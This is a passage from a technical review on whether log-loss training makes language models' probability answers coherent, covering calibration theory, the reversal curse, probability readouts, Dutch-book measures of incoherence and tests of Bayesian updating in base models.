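Log loss does not constrain answers to prompts absent from the training text, so two models could have identical losses even if one gives A and not-A probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 and the other gives both 0.99.

Many prompts in coherence tests are of this kind, some by design. Paleka and colleagues tested models on events that took place after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have read the outcomes. They also built 3,000 consistency checks from questions whose answers will not be known until 2028. Andrews and Sarkar used stock returns from August to December 2025, after the release of their main model, GPT-OSS-120B. Each prompt listed 60 daily returns, so its exact text could not have appeared in that model's training data.

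Tests of base models usually create new contexts, even when the question is common, because their prompts include worked examples. Choosing five examples in order from a pool of 100 gives about 9 billion possible introductions to the same question. Even if the training text contains "Is Paris the capital of France?" many times, it is very unlikely to contain the question after one particular series of examples.

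In such contexts, any coherence must come from how the model generalises from other text. Post-trained models, at least, can be close to coherent there. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about the next day's return in separate sessions, the largest profit a Dutch book could guarantee averaged only 0.002 per unit staked. For a single day's return two, five or ten years later, the average was between 0.007 and 0.008.

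## Whether shared parameters bring the answers into line

The same parameters produce a language model's answers to every prompt, including prompts that never occur in its training text. This could make the answers coherent even though no term of the loss compares them. The best argument for expecting coherence runs as follows:

1. The training text contains far too many contexts for a model to memorise them one by one.
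2. One internal estimate of whether A is true, used in every query form, takes up less of the model's capacity than a separate estimate for each form.
3. Training favours solutions that take up less capacity.
4. With enough parameters and text, a model will therefore come to use a single estimate of A, and its answers will become coherent.

If a model stored a separate estimate for each of a million claims in each of ten query forms, it would need ten million estimates, whereas storing one shared estimate per claim would take one million, plus ten rules for turning an estimate into an answer. Hofweber and colleagues accept that building a model of the world may be the most efficient way to learn a text. They add that a simpler but inaccurate world model might be even more efficient, so efficiency does not guarantee truth. This is less of a problem for coherence, because answers that all came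 from one false but consistent world model would still be coherent.

### What a model gains by sharing

The premise about memorisation is sound, because the capacity bound given earlier is far below the number of contexts in a training text, even for a model with a trillion parameters.

A model must therefore reuse patterns, but these need not include an estimate of whether A is true. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.70 after every question of the form "Is ... true?" and 0.60 after every question of the form "Is ... false?". The model needs only these two numbers, and it is incoherent on every claim because they add up to more than 1. If the correct answers in the training text vary from claim to claim, the model's loss will be high, and training will add estimates for particular claims. Adding them for the most common wordings reduces the loss most, so the simplest solution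 may be an accurate estimate for the common wording and a default answer for the rare one.

A general rule for negation could change this, because it would improve the answers on all claims at once. The gain per claim may be only 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token, as in the earlier example, but the total gain from a rule that covers a million claims would be a million times larger.

The rule must also fit the text. In the earlier example, truthful writers chose the wording that suited the facts, and the frequencies for A and not-A added up to 1.417. On that text, a model that answered with one estimate and its complement would have a higher loss than one that corrected the estimate separately for each wording.

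### Local optimality and calibration

Real models do not reach the exact minimum of log loss, yet many are well calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain this with a condition weaker than reaching the minimum. They prove that a predictor has perfect average calibration exactly when its expected loss cannot be lowered by a fixed rule that replaces each predicted probability with another number based only on that probability.

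If a share v of all the cases with prediction v come true, no other single number has a lower expected loss on those cases, because log loss is strictly proper. If a different share u come true, replacing v with u lowers the loss. For example, a model that assigns probability 0.7 to claims of which 60% are true could lower its expected loss by 0.023 nats per claim by assigning 0.6 instead.

A neural network may be unable to carry out an arbitrary adjustment rule, because the correction could change abruptly between nearby predictions. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also study smooth adjustments, where the correction cannot change faster than the prediction. If the best smooth adjustment reduces squared error by g, then the smooth calibration error, a standard measure of miscalibration, is at most the square root of g. For example, if the largest possible reduction is 0.0001, the smooth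 calibration error is at most 0.01.

A network could make such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained network to have no such easy improvements left. This last step is informal, and it fails for models that cannot make the adjustment. Their example is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. Suppose two classes are equally common, with values spread evenly from −3 to 1 in the first class and from −1 to 3 in the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. Always answering 0.5 would be calibrated, but the S-shaped curve with the lowest log loss is miscalibrated because no S-shaped curve can match both jumps.

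### Calibration of meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues extend this account to whole answers. As in their experiments, they group answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence is the total probability of the most likely meaning. They prove that this confidence is calibrated if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind lowers the loss. Such an adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every answer with the most likely meaning, by an amount that depends only on the confidence.

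A language model can make these adjustments only by changing its next-token probabilities. Suppose the answers that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.7, and 0.6 would be better. The model must multiply the probability of each of these answers by 0.643, then rescale the probabilities of all answers to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the first token "Paris" gets a factor of 0.643 and "Rome" a factor of 1. If answers that begin with "It's" name Paris half the time, "It's" gets the average of the two factors, 0.821. The network must therefore estimate, before producing the answer, how likely the answer is to mean Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the adjustment given these estimates.

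To test the idea, they trained a small add-on for base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The models whose answer distributions it predicted well were also better calibrated. This would explain why base models were miscalibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning, since a model often cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem.

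Two of the three steps in the explanation are only partly proved, including the assumption that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy to learn. Among base models that answered directly, more accurate models were not better calibrated, so the results also do not support the idea that calibration of meanings requires scale.

### Extending the account to coherence

An adjustment that depends only on the current prediction cannot repair incoherence. In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the answers to the positive question (always 0.5) and to the negated one (0.9 or 0.1) were both calibrated. By the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss on either question, yet for every patient the two answers sum to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1. Local optimality in this sense is equivalent to average calibration, so it provides no additional guarantee of coherence.

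Corrections can do more when they may depend on the input as well as the prediction, as in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023). Let f be the prediction for A, let y be 1 if A is true and 0 if not, and let c be any function of the input and the prediction with values between −1 and 1. If the average of c × (y − f) is β, then adding β × c to each prediction lowers the mean squared error by at least β².

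For the 1,000 patients, let c be −1 where the model would answer 0.9 to the negated question and +1 where it would answer 0.1. Then β is 0.4, and the correction changes the answers of 0.5 to 0.1 where c is −1 and to 0.9 where c is +1, so the two answers for each patient sum to 1. Roth and colleagues' procedure reached the same answers in two steps.

The same work shows that when the loss is minimised over sufficiently large networks, corrections that smaller networks can compute would reduce it very little further. If the text's frequencies are coherent, removing conflicts between answers can lower the loss, so training favours it. But to make the correction for the patients, the network must compute, while processing the positive question, what it would have answered to the negated one.

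How hard it is for a model to use the same evidence for both answers depends on where the evidence is. If the patient's description comes before the question, a standard language model computes the same internal states for the description in both prompts, because the state at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones. The evidence behind one answer is then available for the other. If the evidence is a fact stored in the parameters, the network has to retrieve it, and may fail to do so when the question is worded differently.

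### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how completely retrieval can fail. They fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on sentences about invented celebrities. In one set of documents, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another set, about different people, the description came first. A third set presented each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases.

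| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, but a model with 350 million also scored close to zero on reversed questions. When a prompt gave the description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training documents. The models could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, which fits the distinction between evidence in the context and evidence in the parameters.

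A model can fail to reverse a sentence without being incoherent. Many true continuations can follow "Daphne Barrington is", so the description can have a low probability there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that exchanging the two parts of a sentence does not always produce a valid inverse. But each description in the experiment fitted only one person. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 that Daphne Barrington directed this film, coherence requires it to give her name at least 0.5 when asked who directed it.

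The reversed prompts for these facts never occurred in training, so the model's failure to answer them did not raise the training loss. Sharing parameters should have helped in exactly this situation, but it did not.

The effect is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. Post-training may sometimes make GPT-4 decline to discuss private individuals, but Berglund and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Llama-1 base models. They suspect it arises because fewer texts mention the parent first. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. Even a large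 body of text can therefore state many facts in only one order.

A more recent experiment gave models a much better chance to learn the general rule that relations are reversible. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained small models from scratch on an artificial world with 20,000 facts. The training text stated 99% of the facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. A model trained on next-token prediction still scored close to 0% on the missing reversals.

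Reversal is harder than negation in one respect. "Is A true?" and "Is A false?" usually mention the same things in the same order, so the model might retrieve the same stored fact for both. The reversal curse shows that shared parameters do not guarantee coherence, but not how often they fail to produce it for a claim and its negation.

### Comparison with an exact Bayesian

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, tested negation and conjunction in a model whose entire training text they controlled. They generated a text of 204 million tokens from 100,000 facts in the database Wikidata, such as where a person studied. For each fact, the text contained ten plain statements, at least six of them correct, and ten more saying that a claim "is true" or "is false", in matching proportions. Sentences with "and", "or" and "not" always had the correct label.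 They trained a model with 83 million parameters on about five passes through this text, using only next-token prediction.

The model learned over 90% of the facts, but its probabilities differed by 0.23 to 0.24 on average from those of an ideal Bayesian, which Hase and colleagues calculated from counts in the same text. This difference partly reflects the Bayesian's prior rather than incoherence, because the Bayesian starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer. With ten possible answers, seven correct statements out of ten give it a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 10) = 0.40, while the log-loss optimum is 0.70.

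Their tests of logical coherence compare the model's answers with each other. They ran these tests before and after editing the model by training it for 40 more steps to complete one statement with a new ending.

| Relation between the answers | Average gap before the edit | Average gap after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A as a plain statement = "A is true" | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "A is true" = 1 − "not A is true" | 0.22 | 0.23 |
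| "A and B is true" = product of the two parts | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "A or B is true" = sum of the parts minus their product | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The gaps in the last three rows come partly from the text. If seven of ten statements about a true claim support it, "true" follows the claim 70% of the time, but "false" always follows its negation. The exact optimum would then have a complement sum of 0.70. The rules for "and" and "or" also assume that A and B are independent, though probabilities can be coherent without independence.

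The first row is better evidence, because the text had the same proportions in both forms. For claims that the text covered, the exact optimum would have almost no gap. But half of the tested claims contradicted the text and probably never appeared in it with a label. If the model gave these claims almost no probability as plain statements but called them true with a probability of 0.8, they alone could produce the average gap of 0.40. Even then, the model would not have used its estimate from one form in the other. But it easily learned that the probabilities of "true" and "false" add up to 1 within a single context.

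The edits test sharing more directly. One changed the place where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied to San Salvador University. If every form used the same estimate, raising the probability of the plain statement should also have raised the probability of "is true". The model completed every edited statement correctly, but the gap between the two forms grew from 0.40 to 0.52. When an edit should also have changed a related fact, such as the person's most likely occupation, the model's accuracy on that fact fell from 97% to 1%.

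This test is limited because the edit changed only a small part of the network, so it might have altered one form of output and left a shared estimate untouched. Hase and colleagues also note that their small model lacks some basic logical abilities that larger models have. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) report that larger base models update their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem, so the gaps in this experiment may not be the same size in larger models.

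### Architecture, data and optimisation

When the text states a fact in only one direction, features of training other than the loss determine the answer to the reversed question.

Optimisation can work against coherence. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses a simplified model trained only on forward facts. Training leads it towards the smallest weights that separate right answers from wrong ones by a fixed margin. In that solution, the weights that would store the reversed facts are exactly zero, so the correct reversed answer scores no higher than any other. Storing the reversed facts would require additional weights without improving any prediction on the training text. The argument for coherence relied on training favouring economical solutions, but here the most economical solution omits the reversed facts.

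Changing the training data can supply the missing direction. Golovneva and colleagues train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, except within names and other chosen phrases. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions for the same amount of computation.

The architecture and the prediction task also affect whether a model can answer reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in gaps in a text. After training on facts in one order, GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions in one test and Llama answered none. In experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues, a model that predicted hidden words from the words on both sides scored between 60% and 100% on three sets of reversed facts. When they never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, so the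 model never had to predict it in training, its accuracy fell to 0% on all three.

Even when the models answered correctly in both directions, the two answers did not seem to come from one stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states when retrieving a fact and when retrieving its reverse. The two states were far apart, and a simple linear classifier could not reliably distinguish such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. A more complicated link might still exist, but the results suggest that the models had stored each direction separately. Their answers agreed because training had made both correct. Coda-Forno and colleagues propose that future training methods link the two directions, for instance through a consistency constraint.

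## Reading a probability from a model, and what can be mistaken for incoherence

The arguments so far do not settle how coherent a trained base model is, so researchers have to measure it. Every measurement depends on a readout, which can create or hide conflicts between answers.

### Four readouts

| Readout | What it takes as the probability of A | Use on a base model |
|---|---|---|
| First token | The probability of "Yes" directly after the question | Works if examples in the prompt make "Yes" or "No" a likely continuation |
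| Statement likelihood | The probability that the model would write the sentence A | Always available, but not a probability of the claim |
| Frequency over samples | The share of sampled replies that affirm A | Works, but needs many samples per question |
| Stated probability | A number that the model writes on request | Unreliable, because the model may not follow the request |

For the first-token readout, Li and colleagues counted every spelling of "yes" or "no" among the 100 most likely next tokens. They renormalise by dividing each answer's probability by the combined probability of both, which they call the mass. Without this division, the probability of any other reply is treated as probability that the claim is false. Suppose "Yes" and "No" have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.15 after "Is A true?", and 0.15 and 0.35 after "Is A false?". The two raw probabilities of "Yes" sum to only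 0.50, but after renormalising they are 0.70 and 0.30, which sum to 1 and are therefore coherent.

Renormalising assumes that the remaining replies would affirm and deny the claim in the same ratio as "Yes" and "No". If they would not, the error is at most their total probability. With 0.56 on "Yes", 0.24 on "No" and 0.20 on other tokens, renormalising gives 0.70, but the true share of affirmative replies could be anything from 0.56 to 0.76. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that other replies cannot change which answer wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two. Here the gap is 0.32, so "Yes" wins regardless of how the other replies are counted. But a coherence test needs the probability itself, which could still be anywhere in that range from 0.56 to 0.76.

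A readout can fail even when the mass is high. Dragonevskiy excluded questions with a mass below 0.5, but this filter missed three failures. In one, the letter for an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the answers. In another, the prompt format for a reasoning mode took up the position where the answer should have been. In the third, answers from a format with numbered options hardly correlated with those from other formats.

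Estimating a probability from how often an answer appears across sampled replies avoids the dependence on one token. To count replies with the same meaning together, Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model reduce each reply to a short answer. But sampling adds noise, which can make a coherent model look incoherent. If a model's probabilities for A and not-A are both exactly 0.5, they sum to 1, but with 16 replies per question the sum of the two estimates will differ from 1 by 0.14 on average. With 1,000 replies per question, the average difference is about 0.02.

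Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to state its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as numbers in a fixed format. Its 960 answers took only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were 0.95 or 0.05. A base model might respond to the same request by writing more instructions. Worked examples could make it write a number, but they would also suggest which numbers to write. Log loss trains the model to predict the number a writer would put there, which need not match the probability the model itself assigns to "Yes".

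### Why the likelihood of a statement is not the probability of the claim

The likelihood of a sentence is the product of its next-token probabilities, and it can be read from a base model without a question or instructions. However, a claim can have many wordings, which share the available probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even where both would be correct.

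Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, prove what this implies for negation. Let μ(φ) be the probability of a sentence φ as a string and μ(¬φ) the probability of its negation. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1. If any third string has a positive probability, then

μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) < 1.

They add an argument about logical truths. Each should have probability 1, but many different sentences express logical truths, and a distribution over strings can give probability 1 to only one string. Some logically equivalent sentences therefore receive different probabilities.

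In an example from Richardson and colleagues, a base model with 135 million parameters gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 as the end of a sentence about what a computer is not, and 0.00003 as the end of one about what a computer is. The true sentence is far more likely than the false one, yet the two probabilities add up to less than 0.006.

Asher and Bhar conclude that language models must "strongly hallucinate", their term for giving a claim a probability that no coherent distribution allows. This follows only if we treat the probability of a string as a degree of belief. Even if a model perfectly predicted a text made up only of true sentences, its probabilities for a sentence and its negation would sum to less than one, because the text contains more than two sentences. The low sum shows that string probability is an unsuitable measure of the model's belief in a claim, not that the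 model gives conflicting answers about it. Asher and Bhar assign a rational agent's probabilities to propositions, not strings.

Their remedy is to compute the probability of a negated sentence as 1 minus that of the positive sentence. They report accuracy gains of 13% and 91% on two datasets where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such tasks have only a few possible answers. The remedy would fail with the likelihoods of free text, because it would assign a probability of 0.999 to the negation of a true sentence whose likelihood is 0.001.

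Richardson and colleagues instead multiply a token's odds by an estimate of how many continuations are plausible in its context. In the airplane example, the estimate is 53 for the negative sentence and 61 for the affirmative one, which changes the two probabilities to about 0.23 and 0.002. (They print 0.58 and 0.001, which do not follow from the formula and values they give.) The result estimates whether a word is an acceptable continuation, which is closer to whether the claim is true, but the two numbers need not add up to 1.

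Dividing the likelihoods of a sentence and its negation by their sum would make them add up to 1 for every model, so the complement sum could no longer reveal a conflict. Every model also passes a test of the conjunction rule that compares the likelihoods of "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The longer string begins with the shorter one, so it can never be more probable. If the readout includes the full stop after each sentence, either can be more probable, depending on how often writers add a second clause.

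Likelihoods are appropriate for questions about language itself. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) uses them as a baseline for tasks such as predicting the next word and comparing sentences. It tests three ways of prompting the model about the same material against this baseline.

### Measuring a violation

Let a, b, n and c be the elicited probabilities of A, B, not-A and A-and-B. Two simple measures are

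complement deviation = |a + n − 1|

conjunction excess = max(0, c − min(a, b)).

In the running example, a is 0.70, n is 0.60 and c is 0.75. The complement deviation is 0.30, and the conjunction excess is at least 0.05 whatever b is. Li and colleagues also report the same-side rate, the share of pairs in which a and n are both above 0.5 or both below it. For such a pair, a user who accepts claims above 0.5 and rejects those below it would accept both the claim and its negation, or reject both.

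Each of these measures tests one rule, whereas the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book covers every rule at once. Let p_i be the answer for claim i, let M_ij be 1 if that claim is true in world j and 0 otherwise, and let x_i be the number of tickets a trader buys on it (negative if the trader sells). Andrews and Sarkar compute

profit = max over x with Σ|x_i| ≤ 1 of [ min over worlds j of Σ_i x_i (M_ij − p_i) ].

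This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The limit on the total stake is needed because doubling all the bets would otherwise double the profit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* sets no limit, so it records only whether a Dutch book exists.

The profit equals the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any single answer. The proof has three steps:

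1. For fixed bets, the trader's payoff in the worst world equals the lowest expected payoff under any set of weights on the worlds, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest term.
2. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the weights are chosen first and the bets second.
3. For fixed weights, the best bet puts the whole stake on the answer that differs most from its coherent value, and its expected payoff is exactly that difference.

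If the model answers 0.70 for A and 0.60 for not-A, the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, so the profit is 0.15, half the complement deviation. Adding the answer of 0.75 for A-and-B raises the profit to 0.175, because the trader can then sell half a ticket on not-A and half a ticket on A-and-B for a total of 0.675 and pay out at most 0.50. The earlier answers of 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for A-and-B have a conjunction excess of zero but allow a profit of 0.167.

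Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so profits from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. The calculation also gets harder with more claims, since k logically independent claims allow 2^k worlds.

Richardson and colleagues use a score that treats the answers for A and not-A, a and n, as probabilities of independent events and computes the probability that exactly one occurs, a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n. The result is then rescaled so that two answers of 0.5 score 0 and perfect satisfaction of the rule scores 1, which removes credit for satisfying the rule by chance. But the coherent answers 0.7 and 0.3 score 0.16, and so do the incoherent answers 0.9 and 0.4, so a low score can mean uncertainty as well as incoherence.

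### Leans, wording and noise

The study by Li and colleagues shows how to check for other explanations of a violation. It used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the labels describe how one sentence relates to another, for example by entailing or contradicting it. The other 60 concern the conclusions of medical research. For each label X, the researchers used separate prompts to ask whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. This gives 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

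Since one label in three applies, coherent answers to each query form must average to a fixed value. The table shows how far the post-trained Qwen3.8-27B's averages were from these values.

| Question | Coherent average | First-token difference | Stated-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | −0.169 | +0.046 |
| Is it one of the other two? | 0.667 | −0.232 | not asked |

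The first-token answers are biased towards "No" on all three forms. Such a bias produces incoherent answers even if the model distinguishes true claims from false ones well, and a separate correction for each query form might remove much of the bias. It is strongest on the form without the word "not", so difficulty with that word cannot be the main cause.

A constant lean would also produce larger deviations when the model is unsure than when it is confident. Suppose a readout lowered the log-odds of "Yes" by 1 in every prompt. Coherent answers of 0.5 and 0.5 to a question and its negation would both become 0.27, a complement deviation of 0.46, while answers of 0.99 and 0.01 would deviate by only 0.02. A constant lean does not explain Qwen's average deviation, which was 0.296 where its answer to the positive question was least confident and still 0.272 where it was most confident.

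Whether a model appears to lean towards "yes" or "no" can depend on what its answers are compared with. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put questions about legal texts to five post-trained models and concluded that, in English, they lean towards "no" whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. Two of the wordings were "Do you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?". For the second, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in a neutral version of the question, although "no" here stands for the first option. The shares of "yes" for the two wordings should add up to 1, but in Braun's counts they add up to between 1.20 and 1.30 for four of the models and to 0.98 for GPT-4o. By this comparison, four of the five models lean towards "yes".

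Double negation does not seem to be the main cause of Qwen's deviations. Two of Li and colleagues' labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already denote falsity, so a model might misread "not contradiction". But Qwen's deviations were smallest on these labels, and leaving them out raised its average deviation from 0.293 to 0.385.

Sensitivity to paraphrase is harder to rule out. If a model's answer changes whenever the wording does, the negated question will produce a gap even if the model handles negation perfectly. Asking each question in several equivalent wordings and comparing the gaps would test for this, but Li and colleagues did not do so. The closest they came was comparing the probabilities for "not X" and "one of the other two", which describe the same event. The difference averaged 0.106 for Qwen, well below its complement deviation of 0.293. For Jev, the commercial model they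 also tested, it was 0.060, about the same as the complement deviation of 0.064, so wording alone might account for Jev's result.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can have a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to their questions about stock returns, and most of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence. A number like this could shift the answers for a claim and its negation in the same direction, even though one should rise only if the other falls.

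Identical prompts can also produce different answers. Li and colleagues asked questions twice and estimated the deviation that this noise alone would cause:

noise floor = average of |(a₁ − a₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2,

where the subscripts mark the two repeats. The √2 is there because a difference between two noisy measurements varies √2 times as much as a single one. The noise floor was 0.013 for Jev and, on a subset of 20 items, 0.006 for Qwen's first-token answers, far below the deviations they measured. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repeats, so averaging the repeats made them only slightly more coherent.

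### Coherent answers that carry no information

A model whose answers are always close to 0 or 1 can pass most coherence checks even if those answers are no better than chance. Suppose it picks one of A and not-A at random, and gives that claim 0.99 and the other 0.01. The two probabilities always sum to 1, but half of its picks are wrong, and its average log loss is 2.31 nats per question, compared with 0.69 for always answering 0.5. Dragonevskiy detects this saturation by reporting 1 − H(p)/H(0.5) alongside the profit, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. The measure is 0 for an answer of 0.5 and 1 for an answer of 0 or 1. It measures only confidence, so a test also needs questions with known answers to show whether that confidence is justified.

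Uninformative answers can pass coherence checks without being confident. For example, always answering 0.5 satisfies the complement rule. Li and colleagues note that a system could pass all their checks by giving 1/3 to each individual label and 2/3 to each complement, regardless of the item's content.

Differences in confidence can also distort comparisons between models, because answers near 0 and 1 usually leave less room for deviation. Li and colleagues therefore compared Jev and Qwen on the 253 pairs where both gave similar probabilities to the positive statement. The average deviation was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen, a difference as large as before.

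### How much belongs to the readout

Qwen's stated probabilities were closer to coherent than its first-token probabilities, and the errors went in opposite directions:

| | First token | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of a + n − 1 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 196 of 480 | 10 of 480 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 4 of 480 | 47 of 480 |

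Renormalisation explains little of the first-token result. The median mass was above 0.97 for both the positive and the negated questions, so renormalising would shift the complement sum by less than 0.06 for a typical pair. Excluding answers with a mass below 0.8 reduced the average deviation only from 0.293 to 0.292. Renormalisation mattered more for the questions about two labels, where 30% of the answers had a mass below 0.8. Excluding these reduced the deviation between a label and "one of the other two" from 0.343 to 0.278.

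Rounding may explain some of the coherence of the stated probabilities. If a model nearly always writes 0.95 or 0.05, its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to exactly 1 when it gives them different values, and miss 1 by 0.9 when it gives them the same value. This fits the results, because the sums of the stated answers were off by more than 0.1 in only 12% of pairs, but in those pairs they were off by a large amount.

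Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the readout and not of the model's underlying judgement. This assumes that both readouts measure the same underlying judgement. But the readouts also used different prompts, one asking for a single word and the other for probabilities. The difference between their answers might be a faulty measurement of a single belief or another example of a model answering differently in different contexts, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

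Putting related questions into one prompt also changes what a test measures. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities of a day's stock return in one prompt, the model's incoherence almost disappeared. It could then take its other answers into account, which it cannot do across separate prompts.

The first-token probability has one advantage over a number the model states when testing what log loss produces, because the loss scores that probability directly during training. If a base model's first-token answers are incoherent, then its next-token predictions are not coherent as probabilities of the claims, regardless of what another readout would give.

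## Violations measured in base models

The evidence that base models are calibrated is good but narrow. Nakkiran and colleagues' results and OpenAI's GPT-4 histograms measure average calibration, and the good results come mainly from questions answered directly. The tests of coherence in base models used different questions and ways of reading out probabilities, so the calibration and coherence results describe different answers.

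### Updating on evidence

Imran and colleagues tested whether base models from five families, with up to 14.8 billion parameters, change their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires. For each of ten categories, such as novelists, GPT-4o wrote at least five options, 20 sentences of evidence and three opening remarks to place before them.

The test takes two options at a time, for example Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and reads three kinds of probability in separate contexts:

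- The prior is the probability of each name after "My favourite author is".
- The likelihood is the probability of an evidence sentence, such as "I prefer reading social observers", after each name.
- The posterior is the probability of each name when the evidence sentence comes before "My favourite author is".

From these come two numbers that Bayes' theorem requires to be equal:

expected update = ln [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

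observed update = ln [P(Austen | evidence) / P(Shakespeare | evidence)] − ln [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)].

These are probabilities of strings, which are usually a poor measure of belief in a claim, but using ratios removes part of the problem. If many writers use "Shakespeare" instead of "William Shakespeare", the full name has a lower probability in both the prior and the posterior, and this effect largely cancels in the ratio.

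Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons per model. They report the correlation between the two updates, the slope of a line fitted to them, and how often both had the same sign. The table shows results for a small and a large model from each family. The last column follows from the correlation and the slope.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Same direction | Relative gap |
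|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% | 0.80 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 63.7% | 0.88 |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% | 0.74 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 70.4% | 0.81 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% | 0.68 |
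| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% | 0.68 |

The correlation rises with model size in every family shown. Across all the models tested, it has a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. But even the largest Qwen model updated in the wrong direction in about a quarter of the comparisons, and its slope was less than half of what Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose a model assigns Austen and Shakespeare equal probability, and the evidence sentence is 7.4 times as probable after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's. Austen's share of their combined probability should rise from 0.5 to 0.88. With a slope of 0.482 it rises only to 0.72, and with the lowest slope in the table, 0.295, to 0.64.

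A correlation can be high while the equality fails because it ignores scale. A model that made exactly half of every required update would have a correlation of 1. In the GPT-2 family, the correlation rose from 0.477 to 0.595 while the slope fell further from 1. The relative gap combines both numbers:

relative gap = √(1 − 2 × slope + (slope / correlation)²).

The gap is the typical difference between the model's update and the update Bayes' theorem predicts, divided by the typical size of the predicted update, with both updates measured from their averages. It is 0 for a model that updates exactly as the theorem predicts and 1 for a model that doesn't respond to the evidence. The largest Qwen model has a gap of about two-thirds.

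Imran and colleagues rejected a simpler measure, the average squared difference between the updates, because uninformative models can score well on it. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have zero error. The relative gap avoids this problem because it stays the same when both updates shrink by the same factor.

The low slopes show that the two updates disagree, but they do not prove that the models react too weakly to evidence. The expected update comes from the probability of a whole sentence, and each token in that sentence can add some variation unrelated to the author. Because the expected update is on the horizontal axis, random variation in it flattens the fitted line even if the true slope is 1. Imran and colleagues leave the cause open, but they found lower slopes for less probable evidence sentences, which fits this explanation.

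### Two orders of the same sentences

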